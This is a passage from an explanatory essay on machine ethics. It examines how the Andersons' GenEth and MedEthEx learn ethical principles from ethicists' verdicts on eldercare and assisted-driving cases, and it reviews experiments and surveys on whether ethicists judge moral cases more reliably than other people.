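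|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | -1 | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Notify the overseer | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Look for a task | -1 | -1 | +1 | 0 |

Every action scores 0 on the other three duties, which concern harm, lack of interaction and immobility. The robot chooses to remind the patient. Reminding scores two points higher than looking for a task on commitments and two points lower on doing good, so the principle must rank a kept commitment above an equal amount of good, as Ross did. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) tried the approach in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

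### How GenEth builds its list of duties

Michael Anderson described the Nao work as preliminary to GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer". He did so in a comment on *EthEl*, a web page from Franz, the company whose programming software the project used. MedEthEx's designers had chosen its duties and scales before training began, but GenEth starts without any. An ethicist enters a dilemma and two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time, and the program builds up the duties and scales from the ethicist's answers.

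Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define five terms:

- **Feature**: something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or benefit, with a whole number for how far it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
- **Duty**: an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature, with a score for how far an action satisfies or violates it. For a duty to maximise, the score equals the feature's number. For a duty to minimise, the sign is reversed.
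- **Action**: a list of duty scores.
- **Case**: a list of the duty differentials between the better action and the other one.
- **Principle**: a set of clauses that give minimums for the differentials, in the same form as MedEthEx's.

GenEth also proposes a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise it in the opposite case. The ethicist can reject either proposal.

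### Two driving cases, step by step

The Andersons' main example is a car that can take over from its driver, who may be speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. In the second, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing in the way. The scores below are for preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, in that order.

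| | Avoiding an object | Drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Take control | (1, -1, -1) | (1, 1, -1) |
| Leave the driver in control | (1, -1, 1) | (1, -1, 1) |
| Ethicist's verdict | Leave the driver in control | Take control |
| Differentials | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, -2) |
| Reversed case | (0, 0, -2) | (0, -2, 2) |

As in MedEthEx, the reversed cases are the negative examples, which the principle must not cover.

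After the first case, scores run from -1 to 1, so no differential can be lower than -2. GenEth starts with minimums of (-2, -2, -2), which both the case and its reverse meet. It then raises the minimums until the reversed case fails. Raising the autonomy minimum to -1 is enough, because the reversed case's autonomy differential is -2. The principle is now (-2, -2, -1), so one action is preferable to another if it is no more than one point worse for the driver's autonomy.

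The second case shows that this principle is wrong. It rejects the right answer, taking control, because that is two points worse for autonomy, and it accepts the wrong one, leaving the driver in control, because that is two points better.

GenEth resets the minimums and searches again. The clause (-2, -1, -1) covers the first case and excludes both reversed cases, but it does not cover the second case. The program therefore adds another clause, (-2, 1, -2), which requires only that staying in lane have an advantage of at least one point. A minimum of 0 would be too low, because the first case has a lane differential of 0 when reversed. Together, the two clauses cover both cases and exclude both reversed cases.

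The ethicist then adds four more cases:

- A driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The car should not take over.
- A driver brakes for a bale of hay, but a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The car should take over.
- A driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason. The car should take over.
- A driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. The car should take over.

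These cases add duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people, and they widen some of the scales. The final principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

1. It is better for staying in lane.
2. It is better for preventing a collision.
3. It is better for preventing harm.
4. It is better for keeping to the speed limit and no more than one point worse for preventing harm.
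5. It is no more than one point worse for staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

The Andersons summarize the clauses this way: staying in lane is important, and cars should avoid collisions and harm and prevent speeding unless it may be saving a life. But the clauses go further than the summary. If mild speeding scores one point each way, then under the fourth clause the car should take over from a driver only slightly above the limit, although the ethicist's verdict was about a driver far above it.

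The clauses can also contradict one another. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automatic control would steer the car back. Taking control is better for staying in the lane, which satisfies the first clause, but leaving the driver in control is better for preventing a collision and harm, which satisfies the second and third. The principle ranks each action above the other, which presumably makes them equally good.

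The Andersons admit that six cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle. For this reason, *GENETH* describes its answers to untested cases as provisional.

A robot that sorts several actions needs a transitive principle, meaning that if A is preferable to B and B to C, A must be preferable to C. The Andersons say that the preference relation is transitive, but their driving principle is not. Suppose three actions differ only on autonomy, scoring -1, 0 and 1. The fifth clause ranks the first above the second and the second above the third, since each is only one point worse than the next. But the first is two points worse than the third, so no clause ranks it above the third. This doesn't matter for a car with two options, but a robot with six could choose differently depending on which pairs it compared first.

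### When two verdicts contradict each other

*GENETH* also describes a dialogue between the program and an ethicist about whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication. In the first case, missing the dose would harm the patient, and the ethicist says to notify the overseer. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist says not to.

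GenEth at first proposes a duty to *minimise* benefit, because the better action in the second case lacks the benefit. The ethicist rejects this duty. No remaining feature then supports the ethicist's verdict, so the program prompts for another that would explain it. The ethicist enters respect for autonomy.

In the third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the verdict is to notify. But this case has the same scores as the second, where the verdict was the opposite. GenEth reports a contradiction and offers three ways to resolve it: changing one of the verdicts, adding a feature, or widening a scale. The ethicist widens the benefit scale from ±1 to ±2, so that a large benefit no longer scores the same as a small one.

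In the fourth case, the benefit is again small, but the patient won't respond at all. The verdict is to notify, because the overseer needs to know that the patient is not responding. This contradicts the second case, and the ethicist resolves the contradiction by adding a new feature, interaction.

Both repairs are sensible. Slight comfort and the end of debilitating symptoms should not count as the same benefit, and a silent patient may be ill. The program also requires the ethicist to treat like cases alike, which people often fail to do when they judge one case at a time.

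The option to change a verdict is an advance on MedEthEx, which had no such step, and it brings the method closer to Rawls's. But the ethicist in this dialogue never uses it. Anderson and Anderson say that if the original verdicts are correct, the scores must have missed some difference between the cases. That is true, but a contradiction shows only that at least one verdict or the description of the cases is mistaken.

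An ethicist can always keep both verdicts. For example, an ethicist might unconsciously be readier to report a poor patient's refusal than a rich patient's. GenEth would flag the contradiction, and adding wealth as a feature would remove it. The ethicist would then have to approve a duty that mentions wealth, and most people would change the verdict instead. But a more respectable feature, such as how well the patient seems to understand the treatment, can conceal a prejudice. Widening a scale is even easier, because the ethicist only has to say that one benefit was larger than the other.

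The choice of repair also affects the program's later decisions. In the fourth case, the ethicist could have changed the autonomy scores, on the grounds that a silent patient has not made a decision to respect. Instead, the ethicist made interaction a separate duty, so a one-point advantage on that duty is now enough to justify notifying the overseer, even if the medicine does no good.

So GenEth can detect an inconsistency, but it accommodates the ethicist's intuitions unless the ethicist chooses to correct them. It cannot detect a mistake the ethicist makes every time, because such a mistake never produces a contradiction.

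### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's, which avoided having to define intelligence. The Andersons adapted the idea to ethics. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then compared the ethicists' answers with those of the principles GenEth had learned. Anderson and Anderson report these results:

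| Ethicists | Answers that matched the program's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Two outside ethicists | 25 of 28 each | 89% |
| A third outside ethicist | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| A fourth outside ethicist | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| The four outside ethicists | 95 of 112 | 85% |

The last row is the most informative because the project's ethicist had helped to train the program. An 85% match is still far better than the 50% expected from choosing between two actions at random.

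Of the 28 questions, 17 (about 60%) were training cases. The program was bound to repeat the verdicts it had learned from, so these questions test only whether other ethicists share those verdicts. This is a useful check that the MedEthEx study lacked, but only the other 11 questions test whether the program can extend the verdicts to new cases.

The Andersons point out that on every question most of the five ethicists agreed with the program, and they take this as evidence of a consensus. The agreement appears weaker than that. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. Since the project's own ethicist never dissented, the four outside ethicists were evenly split on those six questions, and the project's ethicist supplied the majority.

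The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals, MedEthEx's original dilemma, even though the Andersons had started with medicine partly because bioethicists tend to agree. The Andersons now say that agreement was clearer in the other three areas, and that a machine is less likely to work on its own in an area as sensitive as treatment refusals.

They also expect a better result if they reword the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. Rewording could clear up misunderstandings, but it could also steer the ethicists towards the features the program already uses, and then the test would no longer show whether the program had left anything out.

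Even perfect agreement would not show that the answers were right. If the ethicists all made the same mistake, a program that copied it would score 100%. Low agreement would have shown that some answers were wrong, because two ethicists who give opposite answers about which action is better cannot both be right.

Agreement can still be evidence of truth if the judges are reliable and reach their answers independently. If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. The Ethical Turing Test cannot show whether the ethicists are right more or less than half the time, because it uses their own answers as the standard. They also may not be independent if they learned ethics from the same books and teachers.

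### The defence of expertise and consensus

The Andersons therefore need a reason to trust ethicists that does not come from the test. Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos of the University of Athens interviewed both Andersons for the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues. In it, Susan Leigh Anderson says that applied ethicists who know the area in question have "an expertise that others lack". Michael Anderson adds that people make ethical decisions every day, so they find it hard to see why anyone would need an expert. He thinks it obvious that people who have spent their careers studying a subject may understand it better. He says most people's intuitive decisions are partial, inconsistent and based on only some of the relevant factors.

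The Andersons want a machine to use ethicists' judgements only in a narrow area, on questions where ethicists agree, so their case doesn't depend on ethicists being right about everything. They argue that setting rules for a machine with a limited job is much less daunting than finding the universal rules that ethical theorists seek. They later add that people will agree more easily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. For example, designers can program a care robot to report a missed dose that could seriously harm someone without first settling the ethics of abortion.

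Anderson and Anderson also explain in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that ethicists seem to disagree more than they do because difficult ethical issues get more discussion than resolved ones, just as disasters get more news coverage than good events. In UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, Susan Leigh Anderson acknowledges that there is no agreement on which ethical principles to program into machines. The Andersons' method is compatible with this because it needs agreement only about cases and works out the principle from them.

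GenEth can also help when ethicists disagree. Each verdict comes with a list of features and scores, so two ethicists can see whether they have noticed different features, scored the same features differently or given them different weights. Because each clause comes from particular cases, a robot's owner can trace a decision back to the verdicts behind it. Anderson and Anderson contrast this with support vector machines, a statistical learning method whose models reveal almost nothing about how they reach decisions.

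The Andersons say that if the disagreement remains, machines should not make the decision. They also describe the consensus among today's ethicists as revisable.

Together these points make a good practical case for the method. A care robot will either remind a patient or stay silent, so somebody has to decide when it should do each. Otherwise the decision may fall to a programmer who has never thought about patient autonomy and leaves no record of the reasons. A rule that anyone can inspect, based on cases that ethicists find easy, is better. Critics who distrust the ethicists need to suggest a better source for the rule.

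The claim of expertise needs more support, though. GenEth can expose inconsistency in anyone's judgements, and it prompts the user for missing factors when a verdict makes no sense without them. An ordinary person using it would overcome some of the faults Michael Anderson describes. To justify using ethicists, the Andersons have to show that ethicists are better at spotting features or reaching verdicts. Experiments since 2012 have tested whether philosophers judge cases more reliably than other people.

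The promise to keep machines out of disputed cases is also hard to apply. It needs a rule for how much disagreement is too much, and the outside ethicists split evenly on six of 28 questions, which is a lot. The robot would also have to recognise disputed cases, but GenEth's principles only determine whether one action is preferable to another and do not record how many ethicists agreed. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a later version could attach a probability to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind it. That would help with cases ethicists had already discussed, but not with a new kind of case that an old clause covered.

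The Andersons had long held that machines should not act on their own where they would have to make life-and-death decisions, partly because ethicists disagree about such decisions. In the 2021 interview, Susan Leigh Anderson makes an exception for driverless cars, which she expects to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. She would let the public help decide what the cars should do when someone may die, if that persuades people to accept the cars. She thinks this still leaves the decision with humans, because humans give the cars their rules.

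## 2012 to 2026: experiments on whether ethicists judge better

The Andersons say that applied ethicists have an expertise other people lack. If so, ethicists should judge the same cases better than other people do. Since 2012, philosophers and psychologists have run experiments to test this.

Most of the experiments test whether ethicists are stable, meaning that they give the same answer when only something irrelevant changes, such as the wording. Surveys test whether ethicists agree with each other, which is a separate question because two stable ethicists can give opposite answers. Neither kind of study can show directly that the answers are right, since ethicists could be stable and all agree on a wrong answer.

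### The expertise defence

The experiments grew out of a dispute about whether philosophers should use intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence, as they often do. For example, most people think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy person for his organs to save five patients, and many philosophers count this against some forms of utilitarianism. From the early 2000s, experimental philosophers gave such cases to ordinary people and found that their answers changed with things that should not matter, such as the order of the cases.

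The most popular reply is the expertise defence. The participants in those studies were mostly American undergraduates, and defenders say that trained philosophers' intuitions are more reliable. They compare this to mathematics, where students' poor intuitions about infinite series are no reason to distrust mathematicians. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better.

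### Which judgement moves

The first large test was by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside universities. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem:

- **Switch**: a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch, which would send it down a side track where it will kill one.
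- **Push**: a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone pushes a man in front of it, which would stop the boxcar and kill him.

Some participants saw Switch first and others saw Push first. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table shows the share of each group that gave both actions the same rating.

| Participants | Switch first | Push first |
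|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Suppose an ethicist reads Push first and rates pushing the man as bad. She then reads Switch, notices that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and rates it just as bad. If she had read Switch first, she might have rated flipping the switch as acceptable, but she would still have rated pushing as bad. Only her rating of the switch depends on the order of the cases.

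Average ratings from a second experiment, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2015, fit this explanation. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The average rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

Flipping the switch kills one person and saves five, regardless of the order in which the questionnaire presents the cases. An ethicist can defend approving of it or condemning it, but no plausible ethical theory makes the answer depend on that order.

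A more innocent explanation is that people who read Push first may learn something from it, such as how troubling it is to kill one person to save five, and then judge Switch more wisely. People who read Switch first have to rate it before they have that chance. Professional philosophers probably have little to learn from two such famous cases, but in a better test, everyone would answer a question after reading both.

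Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the usual justification for allowing the switch and forbidding the push. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first.

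The shift was larger when the order of a second pair of cases pushed in the same direction. These cases were about moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver is more to blame if he happens to kill someone. Among philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics, 62% endorsed the doctrine under one arrangement of the cases and 29% under the other. Schwitzgebel concludes that skill in philosophy may partly be skill in finding principles to justify verdicts that have other causes.

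MedEthEx is also designed to find principles that fit verdicts. If the order of the cases changes an ethicist's verdicts, it can change the principle the program learns.

But the 2015 experiment did not replicate the result about the doctrine, which was the hardest to explain as learning. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. The effect on ratings of the cases replicated well.

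### More time and more expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the second experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to give expertise the best chance of making a difference. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

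They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49. The order of the cases affected them just as much as it affected the others.

Some participants saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor and drops a person in front of the boxcar, without touching the victim. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Switch came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

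Specialising in ethics did not reduce the effect of order. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated the two actions the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose only from 42% to 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be chance, since there were only about 100 of them, but it is no evidence that they are steadier.

Philosophers also did no better if they already knew the trolley problem, considered themselves experts on it or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. The comparison between philosophers and non-philosophers was large enough that it would probably have detected even a fairly small advantage, but the comparisons among philosophers were less able to detect one.

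Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by this. They still doubt that a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, would change her answer if the cases came in a different order. But they found no level of expertise at which the effect got smaller.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The same participants also judged a problem adapted from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same programmes by the number of deaths, so 600 people will die under Programme A.

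When the wording was about deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. Among people with degrees in other subjects, the figures were 83% and 43%. These results combine the disease problem with a similar one about a nuclear accident.

That is a difference of 47 percentage points between two groups of philosophers who were randomly assigned different wordings. It suggests that at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently with the other wording, because a smaller share could not produce that gap. The result comes from the first of these problems that each person saw, so learning from an earlier version can't explain it.

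Some psychologists think the answers may be rational. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" could mean that at least 600 will. On that reading, the safe programme would be better in the first version and worse in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people should have answered the same way when the wording appeared in a second problem, but their answers moved towards an even split. The two also think people who know this research would understand that the numbers are exact.

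This problem is closer to the Andersons' work than the trolley cases are, because MedEthEx's harm scale uses both kinds of wording. If a patient will die without treatment, trying again to persuade him counts as preventing severe harm, and accepting his refusal counts as causing it. But an ethicist who scores both actions sees both descriptions, which may reduce the effect of the wording.

### Jim and the twenty prisoners

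Tobia and colleagues tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. They used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain tells Jim that if he kills one of them himself, the other nineteen will go free. Some participants read about Jim, and others read that they were in his place.

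They gave the story to 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers with PhDs and asked whether the visitor was morally obliged to shoot. In a second experiment, they asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible to flip the switch in a trolley case and compared their answers with those of undergraduates in an earlier study.

| Question | Group | "Yes" about oneself | "Yes" about someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
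| Obliged to shoot? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to flip the switch? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The philosophers did have different intuitions, but they were apparently biased in the opposite direction. Tobia and colleagues considered whether the philosophers might have had a good reason for this, such as believing that they would shoot from better motives than Jim. Tobia and colleagues answer that anyone defending the philosophers this way would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true.

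They also accept that their results do not challenge someone who attributes expertise only to ethicists, because they surveyed philosophers of all kinds at a conference.

More seriously, the effect may not exist. The philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann looked for it in a larger experiment and didn't find it in ethicists or in other people. In *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) is just as doubtful about a related study, in which philosophers' moral judgements seemed to change when they could smell disinfectant. Other researchers have often failed to replicate similar experiments. Neither finding is reliable enough to use in the case against ethicists.

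### Adding an option

The philosopher Peter Unger predicted that people would be more willing to push the man if they had more options. Wiegmann and Meyer (2015) tested this prediction in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, and a later experiment extended the test to experts.

Suppose someone could also send the train towards two other people, instead of pushing the man or doing nothing. Pushing the man may now look like the less bad way to save the five. But he would still die, and the choice between pushing him and letting five people die has not changed. If doing nothing was better than pushing him before, it should still be better.

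In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020), Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer found that extra options raised people's ratings of pushing. Expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than other people.

An ethicist scoring a medical case might face the same problem. MedEthEx compares only two actions, but the eldercare robot chose among six. An ethicist's opinion of notifying the doctor might depend on whether the options also include a much more intrusive one.

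### Five biases at once

The evidence most favorable to ethicists comes from the experiment that did not find the effect in Jim's case. In that experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five moral scenarios, each designed to produce a different bias. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most striking analysis afterwards.

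In one scenario, Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can draw it away by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman who is swimming between them. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. Both groups already knew that the noise would save the five swimmers and lead to the fisherman's death.

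The ending made a significant difference to laypeople but not to moral philosophers. The wording of a disease problem like Tversky and Kahneman's affected both groups. Two more scenarios tested whether people keep separate mental accounts for similar losses and whether an unattractive extra option changes their choice. Each produced only weak signs of bias in either group. The fifth scenario was the test of judging oneself and others.

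Across all five scenarios combined, the wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Horvath and Wiegmann think that the moral philosophers had a real advantage in the shark case. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. They ran five tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they acknowledge that the result for laypeople in the shark case would not be significant after a correction. An effect can also be significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both.

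Even if the advantage is real, they call it cold comfort for the expertise defence. Nobody could have predicted without an experiment that moral philosophers would resist the effect of wording in the shark case but not in the disease case. An ethicist training a program can't tell by introspection whether a case's wording is affecting her judgment.

### What kind of expertise could ethicists have?

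Horvath distinguishes two possible meanings of expertise. A master judges far better than a layperson across the whole field. An expert with immunity may judge no better in general but is less easily misled by irrelevant factors.

Experiments have found order effects in chess masters too, but nobody concludes that a club player's opinion of a position is as good as a master's. An international master rated 2400 should lose to a good club player rated 1800 in only about 0.6% of games. If ethicists were that much better than other people at moral judgment, their biases would hardly matter.

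Horvath thinks philosophers are not masters at judging cases. Masters should judge very differently from laypeople, but in the few studies that compare philosophers with laypeople, the two groups mostly give similar answers. He also thinks philosophers lack the right kind of training, because an ethicist who misjudges a case doesn't get the quick correction that a chess player gets thousands of times over.

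In *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, Bach disputes the argument about feedback, which relies on comparisons with other fields. Weather forecasters and livestock judges get direct feedback and outperform novices, while long-term political forecasters and financial advisers don't get it and generally do no better than novices. Ethics looks more like political forecasting, but with even less feedback, because political forecasters eventually find out what happened.

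The argument from similar answers is weaker. A mathematician and a shopkeeper both think that 7 + 5 = 12, and their agreement is no reason to doubt either of them. If ethicists and laypeople agree about an easy case, both may be right. Their agreement supports the verdict, though it also counts against the claim that only an ethicist could have supplied it.

Philosophers may be better at reasoning than at intuition. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophers did unusually well on a test of simple sums with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were much better than other people at evaluating arguments. So training may help philosophers reason about an intuition once they have it.

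In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini reframes the defence to say, roughly, that philosophers' intuitions may be as unreliable as anyone else's, but that philosophers may make better use of them by throwing out the doubtful ones. She points out that Rawls's filters for judgements were meant to do this. The experiments may have picked up fleeting reactions that a careful philosopher would never build on.

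She also thinks philosophers and laypeople are doing different tasks. Philosophers have seen the trolley problem before and laypeople mostly haven't, so the same questionnaire may measure different things in the two groups.

The 2015 experiment was partly a response to Rini, which is why participants were asked whether they were familiar with the cases and had stable opinions about them. Their answers count against her view, but not decisively. Few professors like to describe their own opinions as unstable, so some who claimed a stable view may not have had one. A better test would take philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their published work and check whether the order of the cases changes that intuition.

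In *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, Egler and Ross (2018) give up the idea that philosophers have superior intuitions, but argue that some philosophical practices protect against some errors. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) cite Egler and Ross's paper as evidence that ethicists are biased, although it mainly aims to defend part of the expertise defence.

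The successful example in Egler and Ross comes from the philosophy of perception, not ethics. A straight stick looks bent in water, and some philosophers concluded that what we directly see must be something other than the stick. J.L. Austin replied by examining how people use words such as "looks" and "appears". Egler and Ross argue that experiments support using Austin's method to protect against a specific bias in this debate. They do not expect it to help with trolley problems, where the danger is that a strong emotional reaction to one case will carry over to the next.

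They also distinguish between using an imaginary case to get a verdict and using it to find out which feature produces the verdict. The second use can expose a bias that the first would miss. GenEth does the second when it prompts an ethicist for the feature that separates two conflicting verdicts. This gives the Andersons a better argument than their appeal to expertise, because other people can inspect and test the procedure.

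### From boxcars to hospital beds

The experiments apply less directly to the Andersons' programs than the critics' summary suggests. Philosophers invented the trolley cases to be hard, whereas the Andersons chose cases that ethicists find easy. Rawls wanted judgements on cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life. The case of a patient who refuses a safe medicine because of a false rumour fits that description much better than the footbridge case.

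Some evidence suggests that the order of cases affects judgments less when the cases are clear. In the 2015 experiment, order moved the average rating by 0.3 points for Push, which most people think is wrong, and by one point for Switch. An ethicist who is sure that a doctor must respect a settled religious refusal will probably still be sure after reading about a cancer patient in denial.

Having more time to think is a weaker defence. Doubling participants' time and asking them to reflect did not reduce the order effect. The Andersons' ethicists could discuss the cases and presumably thought for longer than the minute or so that participants took. Perhaps an hour's discussion would reduce the effect even though an extra 50 seconds did not, but the defenders would need evidence for that.

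The order in which an ethicist considers cases is more likely to affect the duty scores than the verdicts. An ethicist may be certain that a doctor should accept a refusal but much less certain whether the treatment offers "some" benefit or a "significant" one. The scores for the rumour case and the facial growth case differ only in that level of benefit, yet MedEthEx gives opposite advice about them. A moderate benefit may seem small to an ethicist who has just thought about a life-saving drug, or large to one who has just thought about a drug for a runny nose.

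GenEth makes this possibility easy to check, because the ethicist enters the cases one at a time. A second ethicist could enter the same cases in reverse order. If the program learned different principles, the developers would know that at least one of them depended on something other than ethics. (They would also have to rule out an ordinary disagreement between the two ethicists, so several people should try each order.)

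### How much ethicists agree

The Andersons rely on agreement among ethicists, but whether ethicists agree depends heavily on the question. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey collected answers from 1,785 philosophers in the English-speaking world. The respondents were almost evenly divided among the three main kinds of ethical theory: 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (which centres on duties), 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics.

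They agreed more about particular cases. In the trolley problem, 63% would flip the switch, 13% would not, and the rest gave another answer. When the only way to save five people was to push a man off a footbridge, 22% would push him and 56% would not. 82% thought abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13% thought it is not.

This supports the Andersons' decision to start with cases and look for principles afterwards, because philosophers who accept rival theories can still agree about what to do. But even in the most famous cases, the majority is well short of a consensus.

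Bioethicists are a better comparison for a medical adviser. In 2024 Leah Pierson and colleagues published *Bioethicists Today*, a survey of 824 bioethicists in the United States. It found these shares who thought each practice ethically permissible:

| Practice | Permissible |
|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% |
| Choosing embryos for medical traits | 82% |
| Helping patients to end their own lives | 59% |
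| Choosing embryos for non-medical traits | 22% |
| Paying people for organs such as kidneys | 15% |

Four of these five questions have a large majority on one side. Assisted dying does not, even though it involves the same duties as MedEthEx's dilemma: respecting a patient's decision and preventing harm. So agreement about refusing treatment may not extend to other questions about autonomy.

These are public controversies, so they probably make bioethicists look more divided than they are about everyday care. But treatment refusals are routine in medicine, and they divided the ethicists most in the Andersons' own test.

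Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists' general ethical commitments predicted their answers, so a developer who picks a few bioethicists is also picking some of the program's answers. Bioethicists were more willing than the American public to accept abortion and less willing to accept payment for organs. Bioethicists may understand these issues better, but the field may also attract people who already held those views, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

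### Steady, unanimous and wrong

The disease problem shows that agreement among philosophers can be misleading. A large majority chose the gamble when Schwitzgebel and Cushman described the programmes in terms of deaths, but a large majority chose the safe programme when the description was in terms of lives saved. A developer who had tried only one wording would have found what looked like solid expert opinion, even though one of those majorities must have been wrong if one programme really is better.

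Stable judgments can also be wrong. An ethicist who always gives too little weight to patients' wishes will pass every test of whether the order or wording of cases changes their judgments, while someone with a better understanding might fail a few.

A direct test of whether ethicists are right would need a way to check their answers. Chess moves can be checked against computers that play better than any human, but as Tobia and colleagues acknowledge, there is no generally accepted way to assess whether a moral claim is true, and most of the methods philosophers like appeal to intuitions. This makes it hard to show either that ethicists are better than other people or that they are no better.

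Unstable judgements reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. If an ethicist would call flipping the switch good on one page and bad on the next, at least one of those judgements is mistaken. Researchers could run the same test on MedEthEx's 18 cases by giving them to ethicists, doctors and patients in different orders and wordings. If the ethicists' scores and verdicts changed less than the doctors' and patients', the Andersons would have some of the evidence they need for their appeal to expertise.

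## 2018: Hooker and Kim's objections to ethicists' scores

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim argued that the duty score ethicists gave an action in one of the Andersons' medication cases was consistent but wrong. They also objected to basing a machine's ethics on intuitions at all. Still, they wrote that nobody had done more than the Andersons to develop machine ethics, and they agreed that a machine needs principles that protect people's dignity as well as their welfare.

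### Whether to tell the overseer

A doctor has prescribed a medicine for a patient to take at a particular time. The medicine will make the patient a little more comfortable, but when the system reminds him, he doesn't want to take it. The system can notify the overseer or not, and neither choice will harm him.

The Andersons' answer is not to notify. Hooker and Kim present the scores behind that answer as (0, 1, -2) and (0, -1, 2):

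| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | -2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | -1 | +2 |

Hooker and Kim reject the autonomy scores. In their theory, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with an action plan, which is an action together with the reasons the agent takes to justify it. People generally do this by coercing, disabling or killing someone, or by suppressing his ability to reason. An email to the overseer does none of these things. The patient may prefer that the overseer doesn't know, but that preference is not an action plan. Even if he plans not to tell the overseer himself, the email doesn't stop him from keeping quiet.

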